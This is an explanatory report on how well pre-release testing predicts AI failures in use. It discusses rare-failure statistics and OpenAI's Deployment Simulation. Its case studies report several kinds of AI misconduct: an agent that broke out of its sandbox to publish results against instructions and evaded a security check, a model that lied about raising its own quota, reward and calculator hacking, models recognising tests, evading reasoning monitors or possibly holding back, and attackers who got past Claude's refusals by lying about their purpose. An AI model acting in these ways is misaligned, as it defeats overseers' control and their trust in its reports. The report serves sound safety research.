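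OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a group that may overlap with the other two.

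These figures are uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to classify. If 0.07 per cent of users truly show signs of psychosis and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it would flag more people by mistake than correctly. The estimates also do not measure ChatGPT's effect on its users. Many people are in distress in any week, and some of them will talk to a product that hundreds of millions use, whether it helps or harms them. Measuring its effect would require a comparison with similar people who did not use it.

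OpenAI introduced parental controls, began directing some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, and consulted more than 170 clinicians on how to improve responses. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests.

This case combines a propensity of the model with a possible effect on users. Testers could have used long simulated conversations to find out whether the safeguards weakened, but the effect of months of use on a vulnerable person is much harder to establish in advance. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already run a randomised trial on the psychological effects of chatbot use, so some evidence was obtainable. However, no ethical trial could expose people in a suicidal crisis to a model with failing safeguards to see whether they got worse. Of the five cases, this one best supports the claim that some harms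 can be measured only through use.

### An espionage campaign

Anthropic tests its Claude models for skill at cyberattack before release and trains them to refuse harmful requests. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers had got past the model's refusals by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

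Anthropic's staff noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out its extent. They closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. The company then extended its systems for detecting such activity. Outside security researchers complained that the published report contained too little technical evidence to check, so the estimate of the AI's share of the work depends on Anthropic's own account. The company also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, which limited the attackers.

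This discovery was a case of misuse. Evaluators could have tested the skills involved on a simulated network, as AISI does, and red teamers could have tried to deceive the model about their purpose. Such tests can show that a campaign of this kind is possible, but not whether a particular group will start one, or against whom, because the group has yet to make those decisions. An evaluator of a strategic use has the same difficulty with an opponent's choices, and usually has less access to the evidence than Anthropic, which could read the attackers' sessions on its own servers.

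### A model that worked around its restrictions

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way round, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

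In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked participants to post results on a public site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. In another case, the model evaded a security check while trying to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

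OpenAI paused access, though it gave no date for the pause or for the discovery. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small number of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. In August, after its agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which described further work on monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

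The episode mainly revealed a propensity, although the model also needed the skill to find the weakness. OpenAI takes it as support for iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. The episode is mixed evidence for that policy, because the unauthorised publication happened during an internal evaluation. A long enough test had therefore exposed the behaviour, although it was testing the model's research skill rather than its obedience.

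Earlier results had also given some warning. The system card for o3, published fifteen months earlier, reported METR's finding that o3 tried to cheat the scoring in about 1 per cent of attempts. In the same card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described an agent that raised its own computing quota against instructions and then lied about it. Longer tests for this kind of behaviour were feasible, though a test that runs for days costs more and yields fewer results.

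### What the published record leaves out

| Case | Kind of discovery | Who raised it | How soon | Was an earlier test feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs | Capability | Users | Within a day | Yes |
| Flattery | Propensity | Users, after hints from expert testers | Within days | Yes |
| Long conversations | Propensity and effect on users | Families, journalists and OpenAI | More than a year | For the safeguards, yes; for effects on users, only in part |
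| Espionage | Misuse | Anthropic | Detected in September 2025 | For the skills, yes; for the campaign itself, no |
| Working around restrictions | Mainly propensity | OpenAI staff | Not published | Yes, at a higher cost |

These cases cannot show how often tests miss something important. Let *B* be the number of serious faults that tests find before release, *U* the number that come to light only in use, and *N* the number that nobody has found yet. The share that only use reveals is then

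*U* / (*B* + *U* + *N*).

The five cases add to *U*. Developers publish only some of the faults in *B*, since a problem that a company fixes before launch rarely makes news, and nobody can count *N*. These cases would suggest that testing is weak if tests had caught 5 serious faults in the same period, but that it works well if they had caught 500.

The record also lacks a count of releases that went smoothly. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, and the sycophancy post describes the withdrawal of only one. But a release that seems to go smoothly may still have a fault. The safeguards that weakened in long conversations were in use for much of that year, and a count made at the time would have treated those releases as successes. The missing data could therefore make the record look either too alarming or too reassuring.

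Most of the detail comes from the developers, who have an interest in how readers interpret it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because the company learns from each system how to make the next one safe. A company that holds this view and earns money from releases has a reason to describe a surprise as something that only use could have revealed. But outsiders can judge OpenAI's sycophancy decision only because the company published embarrassing facts about it, including the testers' doubts.

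In four of the five cases, a feasible test could have caught all or much of the problem, and in the espionage case it could have measured the skills the attackers relied on. This favours the weak claim about what use reveals over the strong one. Even so, developers might not have caught all five by trying a little harder, because they choose from thousands of possible tests without knowing which will matter, and a concern that looks obvious afterwards was one of many at the time. Only the effects of long use on vulnerable people and the choices of an adversary remain beyond the reach of testing.

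How quickly a fault was discovered depended heavily on whether the people affected could recognise it. Anyone could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, or check its guess about a photograph they had taken. A person in crisis is less able to notice that a safeguard has weakened, and the conversation is usually private. A hospital patient given a plausible but wrong dose has no reason to complain until the harm appears, so staff would have to look for such errors. A command staff might never find out that its system had ranked the explanations wrongly.

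## How much can a clean test record say about rare failures?

A long run of tests without a serious failure is good evidence that such failures are uncommon, but much weaker evidence that they are rare enough for a product with millions of users or a decision in which one error could kill. Researchers have proposed two ways to learn more from the same tests. One is to measure how close each test came to failing, and the other is to let safe use at one scale justify a limited increase in scale.

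### The rule of three

Suppose that each use of a system fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* uses all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call the resulting 95 per cent bound of 3/*n* the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/*n*. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a clean record alone cannot show that.

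A developer who runs 10,000 clean tests can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 3,333. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that rate would cause 3,000 failures daily.

| Clean uses | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

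Deployment Simulation, a method for predicting a model's behaviour in use, has a detection floor for the same reason. A sample of n cases will usually contain no example of a behaviour that occurs much less often than once in n cases.

A popular product could collect 30 million uses in three days, but someone would have to confirm that each one was clean. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, the bound becomes 30/*n*, and the developer needs ten times as many uses to support the same claim.

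The hospital has fewer cases but can check them more easily. If its dosing system makes 50 recommendations a day, staff would need to run it in shadow mode for 600 days without a dangerous error to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The command staff is much worse off, because even if its system had ranked the explanations correctly in 30 past crises, and everyone agreed on the right answers, the failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

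### The limits of testing for extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

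Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the faults they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault would be rarer than the last, and the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years to appear in testing.

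Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Suppose a developer has one model check another, and each misses one dangerous answer in a thousand. Together they would miss one in a million only if their mistakes were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers cannot experimentally confirm independence at such low failure rates, because doing so would take as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. Two models trained on much the same text may well miss the same dangerous answers.

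Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, in which a system receives inputs rarely but testers can run it quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. An AI system that advises on a few decisions a day also receives inputs rarely, but it may be slow to test because someone has to judge whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes much longer than producing the answer.

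Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly concluded that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they wrote the paper in response to requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Aviation has a standard of this kind, but its regulators do not ask for statistical proof that software meets it. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Western regulators accept evidence that the developers followed prescribed practices. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for statistical testing, but usually of systems that need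 less extreme reliability because each is only one layer of a plant's defences.

Cars raise the same difficulty at a lower level of reliability. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

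That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. If autonomous cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. For a 5 per cent improvement, it would need 215 billion miles.

The figures are much smaller for less severe harms. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million would be enough for reported crashes. A hospital can also learn much sooner about wrong doses that a pharmacist catches than about fatal ones. But to use the caught errors to estimate the fatal ones, it has to know how the two are related, and a system that reduces minor errors will not necessarily reduce fatal errors by the same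 proportion.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that drew a refusal in testing might draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small sample, look at how fast it rises among the riskiest prompts, and extend the trend to the much larger number of prompts the model will receive in use.

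Let *p*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. This is roughly what a developer should expect from the riskiest of *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ(*n*) + *b*.

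They fit the constants *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. The forecast for a larger *n* is then

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

For example, suppose a developer samples 1,000 prompts. The elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ at the threshold for the riskiest one in a hundred and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest prompt. As *n* rises from 100 to 1,000, the exponent therefore shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend stays on a straight line, each further tenfold increase in *n* shrinks the exponent by another third. This gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. If the developer had tried each of the 1,000 prompts only once, it would almost certainly have had a clean record and seen no sign of this trend.

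To test the method, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, had a model write many prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000.

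The misses matter a great deal for high-stakes uses. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Underestimating the risk is the dangerous error, and the method did so 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

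A developer may care less about the single worst prompt than about the chance that anything goes wrong at all. If each of *n* prompts receives one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Jones and colleagues found that the probability of at least one failure across many prompts could be high even when no single prompt was likely to cause one. When they forecast this probability from 1,000 prompts, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

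Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts of when the riskiest prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts were correct 75 per cent of the time. They also applied the method to propensities, forecasting how often a model under different instructions would choose options that increased its own power or kept it running. These forecasts were more accurate, but the questions were artificial and multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it isn't limited to set options.

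The method could suit the hospital, since staff could measure how likely the model is to write a dose ten times too high even when it writes the correct one. It is less useful when nobody can say in advance what a failure looks like. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample. A developer who extrapolates from 1,000 prompts to a billion has to assume that a straight line fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample holds for six orders of magnitude.

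### When does safe use justify more use?

The rule of three uses only the test record, but developers also know how they built the system, what earlier tests found and how similar systems performed. *Bayesian* statistics combines prior beliefs based on this knowledge with the test record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses that "confidence" has a different meaning in the two methods. In the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence means that a system less reliable than claimed would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of failing during the test, whereas in a Bayesian analysis it is the probability that the system is reliable enough, given everything the assessor knows.

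In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident less than once in 10 million flights, but the other 10 per cent have one in every hundred. A passenger on a brand-new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is one of the bad ones. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk would fall to about 1 in 7 million, because a bad model would almost certainly have had an accident by then. A clean record is therefore much better for ruling out a very unsafe system than for showing that a good one is extremely safe.

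Bishop and colleagues use this to decide how fast use of a new system may expand. In what they call confidence bootstrapping, a little confidence justifies limited use, and if that goes well, the system can be used more. They estimate the probability that the next stage will pass without a mishap, which is easier to establish than a tiny failure rate. The assessor supplies only the prior probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault. They call the method conservative because it assumes the worst about everything else.

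If the next stage is *k* times as long as the clean record so far, the probability of getting through it without a mishap is at least the smallest value of

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*],

where *x*, between 0 and 1, is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. A fault that strikes often would probably have appeared already, and one that strikes very seldom will probably not appear in the next stage either. The worst case is in between. Only the ratio *k* matters, so the same rule applies after 10,000 uses as after 10 million.

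Suppose an organisation has 10,000 clean uses, wants to reach 1 million, and requires at least a 95 per cent chance of no mishap in each stage. The first three columns below come from Bishop and colleagues' results, and the last two follow from their formula.

| Prior belief that the system has no dangerous fault | Size of the next stage, relative to the record | First stage (uses) | Stages needed to reach 1 million | Worst-case chance of a mishap on the way |
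|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times | 2,000 | 26 | 48% |
| 82% | 1 time | 10,000 | 7 | 17% |
| 92% | 5 times | 50,000 | 3 | 8% |

With a prior belief of 92 per cent, the organisation could add 50,000 uses, then 300,000, and pass 1 million in the third stage. To go straight from 10,000 uses to another million, it would need a prior belief of about 95 per cent. That is the same as the confidence it wants to end up with, so the clean record would contribute almost nothing.

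The last column shows that a sceptical organisation that starts at 50 per cent could keep the risk of every stage within 5 per cent and still have almost an even chance of a mishap before it reached 1 million uses. Going slowly gives a fault the chance to appear while fewer people are exposed, provided that the organisation notices the first mishap and stops, but it does not make a faulty system safe. A developer could use such calculations to set the size of each stage in a rollout, but would need a separate limit on the total risk.

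Expanding a deployment also uses up the permitted amount of further use sooner. With a constant fleet of vehicles and *k* = 5, one safe year supports five more. If vehicles join the fleet at a steady rate, Bishop and colleagues show that one safe year supports only √(*k* + 1) − 1 more years, or about a year and a half. Software can spread much faster than vehicles. With the same *k*, a pilot with 1,000 uses a day would need ten safe days to support 50,000 further uses, and a public product with 10 million uses a day would reach that number in about seven minutes.

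When the method is applied to AI, its weakest part is the prior belief. An engineer might reasonably think that a small, simple program has no dangerous faults, but hardly anyone would say this of a language model. Bishop and colleagues make a similar concession for cars that drive on public roads, replacing a failure rate of zero with a very low one. This works only while the expected number of failures at that rate stays negligible. Over 1 million uses, a rate of 1 in 100 million would add at most a 1 per cent chance of failure, which is tolerable. But the assessor would need to be 92 per cent sure of that rate before the expansion began. Tests of ordinary size cannot provide that confidence, so it has to come from knowledge of how the system works or from safeguards around it. The method is much better suited to a narrow system with strict limits, such as a dosing tool that cannot exceed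 a fixed maximum, than to a general assistant.

A more informative prior does not remove the difficulty. On Bishop and colleagues' figures, an assessor who started out 90 per cent confident that a car was 100 times safer than the average human driver would still need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that it was at least as safe as that driver. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, defends this approach as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's because nobody builds a car without taking precautions. It acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence.

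### When a clean record stops applying

The rule of three assumes that the uses are independent, but tests often are not. If a developer writes 100 questions and has a model produce 100 versions of each, all versions of a question may succeed or fail together. The 10,000 tests then provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 3,333 to about 3 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore treats independence as uncertain. A growing record of successes makes dependence less likely under the paper's assumptions, but an assessor has to allow for it at the start. Jones and colleagues' method can have the same problem, since ten near-identical prompts at the top of the list provide little information about the rest of the tail.

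Conditions also change in use. A dosing system with a clean record in a general ward may meet many more patients with kidney failure when the hospital extends it to intensive care. Part of the old record can still count if there is reason to think that the new setting is no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which an autonomous vehicle moves from an area where 14 per cent of scenarios are adverse to one where 9 per cent are. With 200 clean scenarios in the new area, confidence in the vehicle's safety there was 84 per cent. A further 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raised it to only 90 per cent, and adding still more had little effect, because more driving in the old area could not show whether that area was a good guide to the new one. If the new conditions were harder, less of the old record could be carried over, and it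 might add no confidence.

A model update raises the same question about the system itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next on the assumption that the change was an improvement. When engineers fix a fault in conventional software, they can often defend that assumption by examining what they changed. Retraining a language model can alter behaviour that nobody intended to change, as happened when an update made GPT-4o flatter users, so the assumption needs its own tests. Without them, an organisation with 1 million clean uses of the old version should not treat the new one as if it had the same record.

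None of these calculations holds against an adversary who searches for an input that causes a failure. The rule of three bounds how often failures occur when uses are drawn at random from a known population. If one prompt in a billion makes a system misbehave, 30 million random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Jones and colleagues assumed attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. An attacker can also undermine bootstrapping by leaving the system alone during the early stages so that it builds up a clean record.

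## Do models behave in use as they behave in tests?

The rule of three treats each test as a random sample of real use. This is valid only if the model receives the same kinds of input in both settings and responds to them in the same way. Several studies from 2026, nearly all by OpenAI, directly compared how models behave in tests and in use. They found that common safety tests poorly predict how often a model will misbehave in use, and that a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Replaying real conversations with a new model can give better estimates, but only of fairly common behaviour in familiar kinds of use.

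### Three differences between tests and use

Evaluators often choose prompts that are hard, dangerous or likely to make a model fail. These prompts help evaluators find failures but are a poor basis for estimating how often failures will occur in use. OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a set drawn from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared these results with the rates of unsafe answers in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to the test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, but in ChatGPT the rate of such answers fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. On extremism, both models had a perfect test score, but the rate of unsafe answers in ChatGPT rose from about 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies.

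Tests also tend to be shorter than real use. Many are one question and one answer, but people hold long conversations and agents can take hundreds of steps. Such tests could not have shown that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened over a long conversation, or that an agent would spend an hour finding a way round a restriction. After the agent's failures, OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match the mix and length of real tasks. It also found that when it improved the model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model behaved more safely in use.

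The remaining difference is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which makes test results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. In tests, the rate at which o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information then fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The training may have made o3 more honest, but it may also have made o3 better at recognising a test and behaving well in it, and OpenAI warned that this could have affected the results.

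### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also had an automated monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how people oversee or score the model.

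| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model could identify nearly every test when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly with people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

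A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily reason about being tested. On one of the scheming tests, which asks questions about literature, GPT-5.2 identified 99.7 per cent of the transcripts as tests when asked, but the monitors found no sign of awareness in its reasoning during about 300 attempts. The averages for scheming also depend heavily on one test, Sabotage safety eval, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 attempts and nearly all of those in which the model mentioned an alignment test. The 26.8 per cent figure therefore reflects the design of that test more than scheming tests in general.

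OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than September's GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes evaluation awareness harder to measure, because two of the three methods above rely on what the model writes in its reasoning, and they will miss cases where it recognises a test without writing this down.

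Awareness of being tested could also distort tests of capability. OpenAI's biological tests showed little progress between the two models, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the tests and held back. This is possible, but tests often disagree simply because they measure different skills.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

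In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a five-step method meant to reduce all of these problems except the short length of tests.

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. It cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
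4. For each known kind, another model grades the replies. The share that it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading to real conversations and checks the forecast.

Because the prompts come from ordinary use, they are representative of it and contain few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replays of its own conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The other two measures of test awareness were also slightly lower in the replays than in real use.

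That comparison did not cover the usual case, in which a new model continues a conversation that an older one began. A model might notice that the earlier replies were unlike its own. The forecasts for GPT-5.4, which continued GPT-5.2's conversations, are somewhat reassuring because the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in only 2.7 per 100,000 simulated replies, close to the 2.2 per 100,000 in real ones.

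### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours, including lying about a tool's results, helping with violent crime and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were by a factor of roughly 10, except for one by a factor of roughly 20.

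The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show what these errors look like in practice. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
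| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Anyone who assumed that the new model would behave like the old one would have missed this increase. But the method also predicted that GPT-5.4 would state falsehoods half as often as GPT-5.2, when it actually stated them more often.

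How useful Deployment Simulation is depends on what a developer would otherwise have done. Across three releases, the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while Challenging Prompts predicted 7, about as many as guessing would. A developer could also assume that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer to the actual rate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on the researchers' overall measure of accuracy.

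It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed roughly the same. Accuracy on large changes arguably matters most, because developers most need warning of them. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a large predicted change may be an error in the simulation, as it was for calculator hacking.

OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the model's release but before the team had looked at the outcomes. The error figures come from these later forecasts. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not clearly beat either alternative. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found mistakes in the figures they had used for comparison. Correcting these mistakes weakened the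 results for Deployment Simulation, and Williams and colleagues say its remaining advantage over Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmed.

The forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always far more common than others, so last year's rates would probably correlate strongly with this year's too.

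### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Nobody at OpenAI was tracking this behavior, which the company calls calculator hacking and classes as a form of reward hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT across these releases.

When Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their automated audit found the habit. OpenAI could therefore have found it before release with this method, which supports the view that better tests can find much of what use reveals. This evidence is limited, though, because the researchers already knew about the problem, which was fairly common. The audit found no new behaviours in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Assuming it detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample, this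 result rules out only new behaviours that occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

Calculator hacking also produced the method's largest error. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only 3.

To find the cause, the researchers separated two sources of error. Let *r*(X→Y) be the rate when model X continues conversations that people had with model Y, and *r*(X) the rate when people actually use X. Then

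*r*(X→Y)/*r*(X) = [*r*(X→Y)/*r*(X→X)] × [*r*(X→X)/*r*(X)].

The left-hand bracket shows the effect of starting from another model's conversations, and the right-hand bracket that of a simulation that doesn't exactly reproduce the real product, for instance because its web browser works differently. Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the software they used to run the model differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much more accurate, and OpenAI can check this with each release.

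### Agents and simulated tools

An agent's behaviour depends on files, networks and services that constantly change, and a developer can rarely restore them to their state during the original conversation. The developer also cannot let an untested model work on live systems, because the model might cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible response. To make these responses realistic, OpenAI gave the simulator a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

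They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used its programming agent, Codex. To measure realism, they showed a model two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

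This is promising, but the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice inconsistencies that they missed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI warns that even a replay of real conversations can seem artificial to a model if the simulated tools contradict themselves. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behavior. OpenAI still uses the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of forecasts based on internal Codex sessions.

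A grid operator could do something similar with recordings of past faults and a physical model of its network. It would have an advantage over OpenAI because its simulator could calculate how the lines respond from the well-understood laws of power flow.

### What old conversations leave out

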